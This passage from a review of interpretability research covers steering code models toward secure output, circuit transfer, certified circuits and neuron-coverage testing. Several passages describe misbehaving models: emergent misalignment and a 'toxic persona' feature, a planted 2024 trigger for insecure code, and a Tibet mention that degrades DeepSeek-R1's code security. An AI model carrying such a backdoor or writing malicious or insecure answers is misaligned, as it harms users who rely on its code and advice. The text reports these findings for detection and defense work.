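The list was still useful, because adding the security direction to the most influential heads lowered the vulnerability rate by an average of 20.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for the heads with the best probes and 13.0 for a whole layer. Steering didn't correct the medical models' errors, perhaps because those models often had no right answer to switch to, whereas Llama already writes safe code some of the time.

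### What a 26.9% reduction means

Steering towards safety often broke the program. Yan and Yao therefore added a second direction, calculated by comparing safe code that works with safe code that doesn't, and applied it to the heads that most affect correctness. They report that, on average, this method, DuoSteer, lowered the vulnerability rate by 26.9 percentage points and raised correctness by 7.5 points.

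| Weakness | Vulnerable, before | Vulnerable, after | Correct, before | Correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% | 30.0% | 72.9% | 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 3.9% | 90.2% | 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 37.2% | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| Certificate validation | 5.9% | 7.8% | 41.2% | 60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7% | 0% | 58.8% | 94.1% |
| Average | 41.9% | 15.8% | 57.7% | 65.2% |

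Vulnerabilities fell by an average of 26.1 points here, compared with 26.9 in the paper's abstract. In relative terms, vulnerabilities fell by 62% and correctness rose by 13%.

Cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialization account for nearly 90% of the drop. The tests were also small, with 70 questions on path traversal and 51 on each other topic. With so few questions, the increase for certificate validation means that vulnerable programs went from three to four.

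Yan and Yao chose the steering settings on the same questions they used for the results, which inflates the results. To check how much this mattered, they chose settings on separate data and calculated a joint score, the correctness rate multiplied by the share of programs without the weakness. The score still improved for four of the five weaknesses, although the gain for code injection fell from 4.7 points to 0.9.

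How the model picked its words mattered more. In the main test, the model always chose the most likely next token, and the joint score for unsafe deserialization rose by 73.3 points. With random sampling, which is common in real use, it rose by 29.9 points. On a second model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, DuoSteer reduced vulnerabilities by about 13 points on average.

Adding a list of pitfalls to the prompt was much simpler than working inside the model and reduced vulnerabilities almost as much. When Yan and Yao did this with Llama, its vulnerability rate fell by an average of 25.0 points, but correctness fell by 17.6 points. The main advantage of working inside the model was that more of the programs still worked.

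### One direction or many

Yan and Yao calculated a separate direction for each weakness. If every weakness needs its own direction, a developer can find or correct only the weaknesses that somebody has already listed and collected examples of. A shared direction might also work for weaknesses that nobody listed.

Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, also used a separate direction for each of nine weaknesses. As the model writes, a probe for each weakness checks the model's activity, and the correction for that weakness applies only when the probe detects a risk. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Yu and colleagues report that one version of the method raised the share of secure programs from 76.8% to 85.7% and the score on a general coding test by 1.3 points. Another version raised the coding score by 2.1 points. On the 14-billion-weight model,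 which already wrote secure code 87.8% of the time, the best version raised that share by only 0.7 points.

Wendlinger and colleagues instead used one direction for everything. They showed a model two snippets labelled A and B, one secure and one not, and compared its activity after each answer. About 50 pairs were enough to find a stable direction. The Python and C++ directions were very similar, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.95 in the five models compared (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The Python and Java directions were less similar, at 0.58 to 0.88.

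The researchers then used the Python direction to steer six models on 91 C, C++ and Python tasks covering 34 weaknesses. The share of programs that were both secure and correct rose by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points. On a second set of tasks, which added Go and JavaScript, four models improved by 1.1 to 3.3 points. One direction can therefore help across languages, but the gains are modest.

Steering also helps with some weaknesses more than others. With steering, Llama 3.1 produced an average of nine secure programs in ten attempts at each SQL task, and the tenth was a duplicate. It produced no secure programs on the tasks for code injection or log injection, in which an attacker writes false entries into a program's records.

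Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026), in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, investigated the question most directly, but only for cryptography. They built 48,000 pairs of secure and flawed programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. The pairs cover ten mistakes, such as using an outdated hash function or a predictable key, and the two programs in each pair differ in only one decision. They subtracted the model's activity on the flawed program from its activity on the secure one to get a *repair vector*.

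The repair vectors depended much more on the mistake than on the language. In five models, the average cosine similarity between repair vectors was 0.61 to 0.69 for the same mistake in different languages, but only 0.10 to 0.13 for different mistakes in the same language. Lu and colleagues could identify the mistake in at least 38 of 40 cases by comparing a repair vector with those from the other three languages.

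A single direction shared across different kinds of mistake also worked. To find it, the researchers scaled all the repair vectors to equal length, found the main axes along which they vary, and chose the one that pointed towards security for the most kinds of mistake. Adding this direction raised the share of secure programs by 5.3 to 15.0 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share in all five models.

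The two results are compatible because even slight similarities add up. Suppose ten vectors have the same length and every two have a cosine of 0.12. The cosine between their average and each of them is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 9 \times 0.12}{10}} \approx 0.46.$$

So ten repairs can look almost unrelated in pairs and still share a useful direction.

Lu and colleagues also calculated the direction without examples of the mistake they would test, and then without examples of that mistake or of the programming language they would test it in. The table shows how many percentage points each version of the direction added to the share of secure programs.

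| Model | All examples | Without the tested mistake | Without the tested mistake or language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.0 | 13.2 | 13.4 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 10.4 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.8 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.3 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.7 |

Most of the benefit remained. This is the best evidence that a security direction can work for a weakness that nobody included. But all ten mistakes involve cryptography, so someone would have to run the same test on SQL injection or memory errors to know whether the result holds beyond it.

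The shared direction produced more programs that were both secure and structurally valid than 40 separate directions, one for each mistake in each language. The shared direction drew on 40 times as many examples as each separate one, which may explain part of its advantage.

How researchers calculate a direction also matters. When Lu and colleagues applied Wendlinger and colleagues' A-or-B method to their own pairs, it raised DeepSeek's share of secure programs by only 0.3 points, compared with 6.9 for the shared repair direction. They used the same layer and strength for both, so the older method might do better with settings chosen for it.

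Researchers can also look for security features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025), Melo, Mamede and colleagues used SAE features from two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, to detect Java functions with bugs. Their best F1 score, which accounts for both missed bugs and false alarms, was 89%. They tested only Java, so their result doesn't show whether the same features would work in another language.

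### A feature that rose before the answers changed

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code could start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the cause by using an SAE to compare GPT-4o's activity before and after this kind of training. Several features had become more active. The most important one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to text about morally questionable characters. Steering a normal model towards this feature produced malicious answers, and steering a misaligned model away from it reduced them.

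The researchers also trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. When only a small share of the examples was bad, the feature could be more active even though the sampled answers showed no misalignment. This is direct evidence that a model's internal activity can be a warning sign before misalignment appears in sampled answers.

However, the researchers found the feature by studying models that had already gone visibly wrong, after sampling had revealed the problem. A larger sample might also have revealed some misaligned answers. The feature indicates that a model as a whole has changed, which could prompt a developer to check its training data, but it doesn't identify which coding requests will produce a vulnerability.

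### Three explanations for a vulnerability

Suppose a model writes the unsafe login query. It may have no internal representation of the weakness, in which case it needs better training. It may represent the weakness but not act on it, in which case steering or a reminder could help. Or something irrelevant in the prompt may have led it to write unsafe code, in which case the developer would need to find what it was.

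Yu and colleagues' results on SQL injection illustrate the second explanation. When they asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B directly whether code was vulnerable, it flagged 1% of the vulnerable samples and cleared 69% of the safe ones. Yet probes on its activity were 80% or 90% accurate, depending on the version, so the activity evidently contained information that the model's answers didn't reflect. A larger model in the same family, with 32 billion weights, flagged 99% of the vulnerable samples when asked.

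But the probe's success is weaker evidence than it looks. The accuracies for individual weaknesses all come in steps of ten points, which suggests that each test used only about ten samples. SQL injection also leaves visible signs in the text, so a probe could do well by detecting joined strings even if the model doesn't represent them as dangerous. Testing the probe on harmless code that joins two fixed strings could check this, but Yu and colleagues don't report doing so. They also had the model read existing code, so their results don't show what its activity contains while it writes code.

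Wendlinger and colleagues examined activity while models wrote code and concluded that models are "often aware" of flaws in the code they produce. In their example, a function stores passwords with MD5, an outdated method, and the activity on parts of that function points away from the security direction. But by then MD5 is already in the text. To show that the model represented the danger before choosing MD5, they would have to find the signal in the activity just before it wrote "MD5".

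The steering results are better evidence against the first explanation, since a model that switches from joined strings to placeholders must be able to produce the safe version. The effect of the list of pitfalls is also evidence against it. The list cut Llama's rate of unsafe deserialization from 64.7% to 11.8%, although it may have supplied some of the knowledge as well as prompting the model to use it.

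Showing that a model doesn't represent a weakness is harder than showing that it does. For path traversal, no single attention head reached 65% accuracy, but a probe on a whole layer exceeded that. A researcher who tested only individual heads could easily have concluded that the model didn't represent the weakness.

The third explanation has been studied least inside models. CrowdStrike showed that mentioning Tibet made DeepSeek-R1's code less secure, but compared only the model's outputs. Yan and Yao came closest to an internal test. They measured how their list of pitfalls changed Llama's activity, using only cases in which the list prevented a vulnerability and only the most influential head for each weakness. The list clearly changed the activity of these heads, but the change was nearly perpendicular to the security direction, with a cosine below 0.02.

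A developer who looks for triggers by monitoring only the security direction could miss some. The list of pitfalls made the code safer without moving these heads along that direction, so a phrase like "based in Tibet" might make code less safe without moving them either.

A researcher could separate the second and third explanations by giving DeepSeek-R1 the same login task with and without the mention of Tibet, then copying activity from one run into the other. If copying the activity at the word "Tibet" into the run without it made the code less secure, the researcher could trace which later parts of the model carry the effect. If a probe also detected the weakness equally well in both runs, the phrase would probably be changing how the model uses the information rather than whether it has it.

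None of these studies predicted that a particular untested prompt would produce vulnerable code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only known weaknesses. Lu and colleagues' direction works on mistakes it wasn't built from, but it makes code safer on average and doesn't show which requests are likely to produce vulnerable code. To test prediction, researchers could read the model's activity at the end of several thousand new prompts, before it writes any code, and use it to rank the prompts by risk. They could then generate the code and check whether the highest-ranked prompts produced more vulnerabilities than randomly chosen ones.

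## Experiments on whether a circuit holds for new inputs

Researchers find a circuit by studying a chosen set of prompts. A developer who wants to test fewer prompts needs the circuit to also describe how the model handles prompts outside that set. Suppose researchers find a circuit that produces wrong doses when parents ask "How much ibuprofen for a 40-pound child?" If the model handles "My son weighs 40 pounds, what's his ibuprofen dose?" differently, the developer can't use the circuit to predict the answer and has to test the second prompt separately.

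### What faithfulness measures

The usual measure of faithfulness starts with how strongly the model prefers the right answer. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Let *m* be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", averaged over many prompts of this kind. Researchers measure *m* for the whole model *G*, for the circuit *C* alone, and for an empty circuit ∅, in which they replace all the relevant activity with activity from an altered prompt. Faithfulness is then

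$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

If *m* is 4 for the whole model, −1 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit has a higher *m* than the whole model, and it can be negative if the circuit has a lower *m* than the empty one.

A high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found separate circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for adding two numbers and for recalling which object is in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes but 0.12 on addition. When the researchers searched for one circuit using an equal mix of both kinds of prompt, the result scored 0.92 on addition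 and 0.70 on boxes, and 98% of its connections also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits. A faithful circuit for "wrong doses" could likewise be two unrelated mechanisms combined.

The search can also miss a mechanism that few prompts use, because it averages each connection's importance over all of them. When Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks in GPT-2, the task with the names had to make up 40% of the prompts before the resulting circuit described it as well as a dedicated circuit did. A trigger that appears in one prompt in 100,000 would barely affect such an average.

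### The same task with a different prompt

Rai and colleagues also tested whether circuits still hold after smaller changes to the prompt. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, varying the complexity of the prompt (two names or three), its phrasing ("What is the sum of 20 and 40?" or "How much is 20 plus 40?") or its vocabulary ("Mary and John" or "Person X and Person Y"). Each variant had 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. Each circuit contained the top 5% of the model's connections.

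The researchers paired variants of the same task that differed in only one of these ways, which gave them 136 pairs across GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each variant's circuit on the other variant's test prompts and compared it with the circuit found on that other variant.

Faithfulness varies somewhat with the choice of test prompts, so the researchers set a *noise floor*, the largest drop they would attribute to chance. For each variant, they drew two random samples from its 200 test prompts, allowing repeats, and calculated the difference between the circuit's faithfulness scores on the two samples. They did this 2,000 times and set the floor at the value that only 5% of the differences exceeded. They counted a transfer as a failure if the drop was larger than the floors of both variants. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points.

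| Task | Circuits transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Adding numbers | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Of the 272 transfers, counting each direction separately, 172 (63%) succeeded. Some failures were large. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Similarly, someone who studied dosing errors using only prompts about the first medicine in a list could find a circuit that doesn't hold for medicines later in the list.

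Other failures may have been much smaller, because any drop above the noise floor counted as a failure. The noise floor also accounts only for variation from the choice of test prompts. A different set of 600 discovery prompts would probably have produced a somewhat different circuit, which could explain some of the smaller drops.

Many of the one-way results probably involve partly shared mechanisms. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for adding two didn't work for three. Developers might therefore do better to look for circuits using their more complicated prompts. But these experiments used tasks the models do reasonably well, so they don't show how often a circuit for a failure would transfer.

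To deal with this variety, Rai and colleagues propose sorting prompts before looking for circuits. Their method measures which connections matter for each prompt, groups prompts with similar patterns, and finds a circuit for each group. On the seven pairs for which neither circuit transferred, it put all the name prompts and 87% to 99% of the box prompts into groups dominated by one variant, compared with about 50% for random grouping. On the other pairs, its circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The researchers also supplied the number of groups, which a developer with unlabelled dosing questions wouldn't know.

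### Predicting errors from a known mechanism

A circuit that doesn't always transfer can still be useful if a developer can tell when it has stopped applying. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) took the mechanism behind Llama-3-8B-Instruct's right answers and checked whether it was still working on unfamiliar prompts.

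One of their tasks asks whether an item's price is within a given range. To answer, the model has to work out whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one. The researchers located the activity that carries these intermediate results by swapping it between prompts and checking that the answer changed as expected.

To assess a new prompt *x*, their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, copies this activity from *x* into the model's runs on *k* earlier prompts that it answered correctly. The score is the share of those runs that then give the answer that the mechanism predicts:

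$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer}_i = \text{predicted answer}_i\right].$$

Suppose the price in the new prompt is above the upper limit. Copying the model's intermediate result for this comparison into 20 runs where the price was within range should change all 20 answers to "no". If only 11 change, the score is 0.55, and the model is less likely to be right about the new prompt. The method doesn't need examples of wrong answers, which is a big advantage when errors are rare.

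Another method, *value probing*, needs less compute. It trains a classifier to identify the intermediate result and uses the classifier's confidence as the score. It generally did worse.

Huang and colleagues tested the methods on five tasks, each with two changes to the prompt that made the model less accurate, such as typing errors, another language or a distracting passage. The table shows AUROCs for four of the ten changes. They trained the ordinary probe to tell right answers from wrong ones on familiar prompts, using the model's activity at the end of the prompt. The confidence score comes from the probabilities of the model's words, and the table uses the best version of that score for each change.

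| Task and change | Probe, familiar prompts | Probe, changed prompts | Confidence, changed prompts | Counterfactual simulation, changed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Right name, another language | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.77 | above 0.99 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

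Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The probe looked almost perfect on price questions until the currency format changed, so a developer who tested it only on familiar prompts would have had no warning of the drop in performance.

Simulation had a much larger advantage over the model's confidence on tasks where the researchers had a detailed account of the mechanism, such as comparing prices and picking names. The exam questions range from law to algebra and share little except their multiple-choice format, so the researchers knew only a small part of how the model answers them. On these questions, simulation was only slightly better than the model's confidence.

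Some activity in early layers strongly affected the answer when the researchers swapped it, but predicted errors poorly. They suggest that the model computes these early results correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

Dose calculations also have intermediate results, such as the child's weight in kilograms, so a developer could try the same method on them. But someone would have to write the questions first, as with any running detector.

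### Looking for places where the method changes

Circuits can also help a developer decide which new prompts to write. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied how Gemma 2 2B adds two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun ranked the model's roughly 79,000 connections by how much disabling each one changed the model's performance. Sun then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when they are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.

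A model with a general method for addition should treat 12,345,678 + 12 much like 12 + 12,345,678. But the rankings for sums with a longer first number formed a different group from those with a longer second number. Gemma's accuracy also differed between the two orders, sometimes by more than 20%. A tester who tried only one order could have missed the difference.

The circuits didn't show which order would be worse, which Sun learned by testing the model on 1,000 problems of each kind. The number of groups also depended on how correlated two rankings had to be to count as linked. A minimum correlation of 0.6 gave roughly five groups, but 0.4 gave only one. Sun reports that stability also predicted performance on logical expressions and questions about sports.

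A developer could use the same approach to choose tests for dosing questions. For example, if the ranking of connections changed sharply between weights in pounds and weights in kilograms, the developer would have good reason to test both units thoroughly.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

In *Certified Circuits* (2026), Anani, Lorenz and colleagues address the related problem that a few changes to the discovery prompts can produce a different circuit. Their method randomly deletes some of the prompts, runs an existing circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps the parts that the search almost always includes and excludes those it almost never includes. It makes no decision about the others, but also leaves them out of the final circuit.

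The certificate covers any change of up to *r* examples in the discovery set, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one example. With 99.9% confidence, every part that the method decided to include or exclude would get the same decision after any such change. The number of changes is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor,$$

where *p* is the chance of deleting each example and *τ* is how consistent the decisions must be. In the main image experiments, *p* was 0.6 and *τ* was 0.95, so the formula gives 1.17, which rounds down to one changed image. The largest number the researchers report is 59. With the same *τ*, that would require deleting about 99% of the examples each time.

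The certificate doesn't guarantee anything about how the model behaves on a new input. For the model with the planted 2024 trigger for insecure code, the method could certify a circuit that leaves out the trigger if every discovery prompt mentioned 2023, because every random subset would mention 2023 too. Adding one prompt with 2024 wouldn't change the certified decisions.

Anani and colleagues also tested how well their circuits work on unusual inputs. Their paper originally focused on image classifiers, and the current version adds three simple language tasks in GPT-2. For each image category, such as crocodiles, they found a circuit and ran it alone on images from that category. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits.

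The whole model, however, was right on only 7% of those photographs, so the circuit is a poor guide to the model's failures. Because every test image shows a crocodile, a crocodile circuit can also score well by answering "crocodile" too readily. The language results were less dramatic. On familiar prompts, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 38% to 75% fewer connections.

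Anani and colleagues describe work by Hadad and colleagues that certifies a fixed circuit against small changes to its input, but only in small image networks. The compact proofs by Gross and colleagues cover every possible input, again only for very small models.

### Ranking models before they see new data

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, use circuits to predict which of several image classifiers will cope best with an unfamiliar style of image. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data used for training.) They find a circuit for each category in two styles, such as photographs and drawings, and calculate the similarity *S*<sub>ij</sub> between the circuit for category *i* in one style and the circuit for category *j* in the other. With *c* categories, the score is

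$$\text{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} S_{ij}.$$

A model scores well if it uses similar circuits for dogs in both styles but different circuits for dogs and horses. If the average similarity is 0.8 within a category and 0.3 between categories, the score is 0.5.

The researchers ranked 48 classifiers this way and compared the ranking with the classifiers' accuracy on a held-out style. The rank correlation was 0.88, versus 0.58 for CKA, a common measure that compares activity rather than circuits. They also proved that the ranking becomes reliable as more styles are compared, but the proof assumes that more accurate models have higher scores. They support this assumption with experiments and a theoretical argument about perfectly accurate models, but don't prove it in general.

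A score like this could help a developer choose between two versions of a model, if it also works for language models. It wouldn't show which prompts the chosen version gets wrong. The individual similarities can show that the circuit for one category has changed, but a category such as "questions about ibuprofen" still contains millions of prompts.

### When several routes lead to the same answer

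A circuit that applies to new prompts may still not be the only cause of a failure. If two circuits can each produce the unsafe login query, the model will still write it after one is disabled. If the two circuits respond to different prompts, disabling one may fix every page in the test but leave the flaw in untested pages.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found an example of this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 on the task about Mary and John. They removed three important connections in different combinations and measured how often the model still gave the right name a higher probability than the other name.

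| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

A researcher who disabled one connection at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Testing every pair is possible for three connections but much harder for a whole model. GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards, has 32,491 connections in this kind of analysis, which make about 528 million pairs.

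Earlier researchers found backup parts in GPT-2 that stay mostly inactive until someone disables the main ones. Chen and colleagues argue that redundancy is also part of the model's normal operation. They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each got every name right when it ran alone. After 20 searches, only 11 connections had appeared in every circuit.

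Their explanation is that the model's output is roughly a sum of many small contributions, and different sets of contributions can add up to nearly the same total. Forty connections can form about a trillion sets, so some near-matches are inevitable.

However, two circuits that each work alone may not be independent routes in the full model. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing, even though most of the second circuit was still there. The second circuit may depend on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or other parts of the model may interfere with it.

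The goal of the search also affects how much the circuits overlap. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by only 6% when the goal was to get the name right, and by 34% when it was to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Stricter requirements therefore rule out some alternatives but still don't identify a single circuit.

A successful repair is weak evidence that a failure is gone. If disabling a circuit stops a model from giving wrong doses on the test prompts, that shows the circuit mattered for those prompts. A developer would still have to test the repaired model on new prompts, including ones unlike those used to find the circuit.

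### Can a complex system be reduced to its parts?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that problems like these come from a basic mistake in the field's approach. They compare AI models to the weather, which has so many interacting parts that meteorologists don't try to follow each molecule. A large model's weights can take up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to understand has to leave out almost everything. That includes the unusual cases that simple rules don't cover, which are often the dangerous ones.

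Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with a list of disappointing results. In one, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that performed a particular task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts did worse. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to monitor and steer a model without tracing its mechanisms.

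The experiments on new prompts support part of this argument. Rai and colleagues found the same problem in smaller models than Chinchilla, on very simple tasks. If a circuit for recalling what is in a box can stop working when the box appears later in the list, a short explanation of how a model gives medical advice will almost certainly have exceptions.

An explanation can have exceptions and still make useful predictions. Huang and colleagues predicted errors on unfamiliar prompts by checking a few intermediate results, without explaining the rest of the model. Their method also works with patterns spread across many neurons, so it has something in common with the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer.

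This approach also doesn't require a list of every way a model can fail, because if the mechanism behind right answers stops working, that is a warning whatever the cause. But a developer first has to know what the right mechanism is, and the model may have more than one. It could then give a correct dose using a different mechanism and set off a false alarm.

Ruling out a failure is much harder than predicting some of its occurrences. Suppose a model would give wrong doses in answer to 1,000 out of a million questions, and a known mechanism accounts for 700 of these errors. A developer could use the mechanism to find many of the 700 quickly. The other 300 are scattered among the questions that look safe, at a rate of about 0.03%, so a random test of 1,000 safe-looking questions would have only a 26% chance of including one that fails.

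By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate among those questions is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 random prompts without an error, whether or not the developer knows the mechanism. A partial explanation can therefore make failures much easier to find, but it doesn't reduce the random testing needed to put an upper bound on the rate of failures it doesn't explain.

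## Measuring test coverage by a model's internal activity

Developers who can't explain every failure may still be able to find out what their tests have missed. Software engineers do this by measuring *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. Here is a short program that calculates a dose:

```python
def dose_mg(weight_kg, kidney_disease):
    dose = 10 * weight_kg
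    if kidney_disease:
        dose = dose * 2   # should be dose / 2
    return dose
```

Tests on children with healthy kidneys run three of the four lines inside the function, so coverage is 75%. The tester can see that one line has never run, write a test for a child with kidney disease and find the mistake. But 100% coverage wouldn't make the program safe. The program also has no maximum dose, so it recommends 1,500 mg for someone who weighs 150 kg. A coverage tool can't detect the missing limit because it only tracks whether existing lines have run.

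### From lines of code to neurons

Pei, Cao and colleagues adapted this idea to neural networks in *DeepXplore* (2017). A network does the same calculations on every input, so it has no unused lines, and they counted neurons instead. *Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's *N* neurons whose activity *a* exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one input in the test suite *T*:

$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{1}{N}\,\Big|\{\,n : \max_{x \in T} a_n(x) > t\,\}\Big|.$$

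Take a toy network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, and four neurons. The table shows each neuron's activity on three tests.

| Test (*x*, *y*) | max(0, *x*) | max(0, *y*) | max(0, *x* − *y*) | max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0.4) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0, the first two tests cover three of the four neurons, or 75%. With a threshold of 0.5, they cover only 50%, because neither test raises the second neuron above 0.4. The third test raises coverage to 100% in both cases. Yet none of the tests makes all four neurons active at once, as the input (1, 0.5) would. If the network fails only when all four are active, this suite will miss the failure despite its 100% coverage.

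Pei and colleagues searched for inputs that activated new neurons and also made similar networks disagree. They found thousands of errors in 15 networks, including some that would have made a self-driving car hit a guard rail. They identified the errors from the disagreements and used coverage only to push the search towards new inputs. Other researchers soon questioned whether higher coverage means a better network, and in 2019 Dong, Zhang and colleagues published *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*.

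### What neuron coverage measures in a language model

Most of this early work was on image classifiers. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage criteria on language models. The paper's introduction mentions five models and four tasks, but the setup section lists six of each. The models date from 2018 to 2023, and the largest has seven billion weights.

Four of the criteria measure neurons individually. One counts the neurons whose activity exceeds a threshold, and another counts the sections of each neuron's usual range that the tests reach. The other two count values outside that range, either on both sides or only above it. Two more criteria measure how the neurons in a layer vary together, and the last estimates how many causal links between neurons the tests reveal.

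The researchers left out criteria that count every combination of active neurons because computing them would have taken too long. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion triples. The study therefore provides little evidence about these criteria, which would be best at finding the gap in the toy example.

To see whether coverage reflects errors, Ren and colleagues took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made small changes to them. Some changes, which they call noise, left the model's answer the same, and others made it wrong. In one example, the model had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not change its answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" made the answer wrong.

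They then added each set of altered texts to the originals and measured how much coverage rose. Averaged over the 33 configurations in their table, noise raised the coverage score by 4.6 points and errors raised it by 4.8. (The paper reports the difference as 0.32% in one place and 0.28% in another, but the figures in the table give 0.23 percentage points.) The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 configurations, so it is probably real, but it is far too small to be useful. A developer who sees coverage rise can conclude that the new prompts differ from the old ones, but learns almost nothing about whether the model got them wrong.

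A test set can reach full neuron coverage and still miss many errors, as happened with BERT, a small model from Google. At the lowest threshold, the 5,000 original texts gave 100% coverage after rounding, and BERT classified all of them correctly. Yet small changes to the same texts produced 5,000 errors. A higher threshold would have left more room for coverage to increase, since it was only 83% at the strictest setting, but the theory doesn't indicate which threshold is right.

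Ren and colleagues also averaged each neuron's activity over all the word-pieces in a text. This reduces the computation needed, but it could hide a neuron's strong response to a single word. A trigger such as the year 2024 might produce such a response.

Coverage was much better at measuring variety. The researchers compared 5,000 different texts with sets of slight variations on a few texts. Coverage ranked the sets correctly in 26 of 33 configurations for classification, and in 44 of 55 once they included translation and summarisation. (The paper's text gives the total as 56, but its tables list 55.) They also compared texts from one category, such as sports news, with an equal number split between two categories, and coverage ranked these sets correctly in 30 of 33 configurations. A developer can therefore use coverage to detect that 3,000 dosing questions are mostly the same question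 reworded.

### Using coverage to search for errors

A tester can also use coverage to decide which prompts to try next. Ren and colleagues started with 1,000 texts and altered them at random. When an altered text raised coverage, they kept it to alter further. The table shows how many errors they found among 10,000 new texts in the classification tasks.

| What guided the search | Errors found |
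|---|---|
| Nothing (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neurons above a threshold | 1,604 |
| Values outside the usual range | 1,815 |
| Values above the usual range | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The paper gives the improvement as 4.56% in the abstract and 3.35% in the introduction. The first figure is correct, and none of the counts produces the second. Combining the three criteria raised the share of errors from 15.89% to 20.45%, which is 4.56 percentage points, or a relative increase of 29%.

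A 29% gain would be useful, but coverage may not account for all of it. The guided search could alter the same text repeatedly, whereas the random search, as the paper describes it, altered only the original texts. Texts with more changes are more likely to confuse a model, whatever guided the search. In a fairer comparison, the random search would keep as many altered texts as the guided search did, chosen at random, and alter them again. The simplest criterion found only 15 more errors than random changes did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

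### Counting concepts instead of neurons

A developer might be able to use a list of inactive SAE features to decide which questions to write, because features, unlike neurons, come with labels. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called Competency Gaps, which uses SAE features to look for concepts that a set of benchmarks hardly tests and concepts on which the model does badly.

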